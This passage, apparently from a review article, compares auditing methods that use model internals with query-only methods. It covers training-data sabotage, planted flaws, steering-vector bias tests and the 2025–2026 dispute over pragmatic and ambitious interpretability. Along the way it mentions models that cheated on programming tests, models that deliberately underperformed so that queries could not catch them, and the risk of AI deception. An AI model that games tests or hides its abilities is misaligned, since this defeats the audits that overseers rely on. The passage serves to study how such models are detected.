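The investigator sometimes missed relevant evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may miss less of this evidence. Their results therefore measure how well one fairly small model used particular tools, and don't set a limit on what could be learned from the internals.

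Two other comparisons also found little or no benefit from the internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a search for language models sabotaged through their training data. For each of 108 such models, the auditor had to pick out the affected task from 141 candidates. A method based on the models' output probabilities did better than two methods that compared internal states with those of the original model. Internal methods ranked every affected task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean versions of the fine-tuned models, which a real auditor may not have.

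Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested much smaller models that predict how stroke patients will recover. They planted a flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports Liu and Yang could check failed their test. A script they wrote for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

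For two neural networks without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra could use the weights as well as queries to write a simpler formula that reproduced each network's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone. Liu and Yang had found a similar result in an earlier study of simulated networks. But these networks had only 25 input variables, and each planted group covered between 6% and 13% of the patients, so ordinary queries would often include it. The result doesn't extend to a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs.

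Internal access did better than queries in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which tested language models for bias by changing their activations directly. This often had a substantial effect where changing the input had shown little. A different set of input changes then confirmed the bias, so queries could reveal it, but the auditors' first choice of queries had not. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

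An auditor with the weights can also run the model, so full access can't provide less information than queries alone. When internal tools do worse than queries, it is because they take up the auditor's time or produce false leads. Shifting activations towards honesty, for instance, made models report faults they didn't have. The most successful querying techniques let the auditor write part of the model's answer or have the model write the user's messages, which not every company's interface allows.

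### The disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how much this work can eventually deliver. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He argued that people shouldn't deploy very powerful systems without understanding them, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

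Neel Nanda, who leads research on model internals at Google DeepMind, doubted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that any current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or its behavior, would be reliable enough to rule out deception in a highly capable model. He still wanted researchers to study the internals, as one safeguard among several that might fail in different ways.

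In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress it into a description short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to look for large-scale patterns in the activations, such as one that corresponds to honesty, without first explaining individual neurons and circuits. This method is still model-driven because it examines activations rather than relying on queries alone, so the dispute is partly about which internal parts to study.

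By the end of 2025, the two main camps had names. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic" approach after disappointing progress towards fully reverse-engineering models, including in their own work on sparse autoencoders. They proposed to start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just prompting the model. On this view, a complicated internal method is worth using only if it does better than a simple one. The audit comparisons are tests of this kind, and internal methods have often failed them.

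Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse networks, defended the "ambitious" approach, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. He argued that if nobody knows why a method works on today's models, it may fail on later ones, whereas real understanding is more likely to carry over. He also thinks the field can measure its progress, for example by how small a circuit can be while still doing its task. On this view, a poor audit result today is weaker evidence against the approach because the tools are unfinished.

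The evidence so far favours the pragmatic side on what auditors should do now. It doesn't refute the ambitious side, since nobody has audited a capable model using a complete explanation of it. The findings of Méloux and colleagues are a more serious problem for the ambitious side, because many explanations remained even with complete access to the weights of a network with a handful of neurons. Stricter tests may rule some out, as they do for the twin network, but nobody has shown that only one would remain.

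Barez and colleagues take a middle position in their November 2026 survey. They call the limits of current methods "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" and recommend combining internal analysis with tests of behaviour, which take fewer resources. In their view, internal analysis is necessary to verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. This is true in principle, as the proof that the example network's output never exceeds 1 shows, but that proof works because it covers every weight in the network. An explanation that covers only part of a language model has the same weakness as a finite set of queries, since the capability could lie in the unexplained part.
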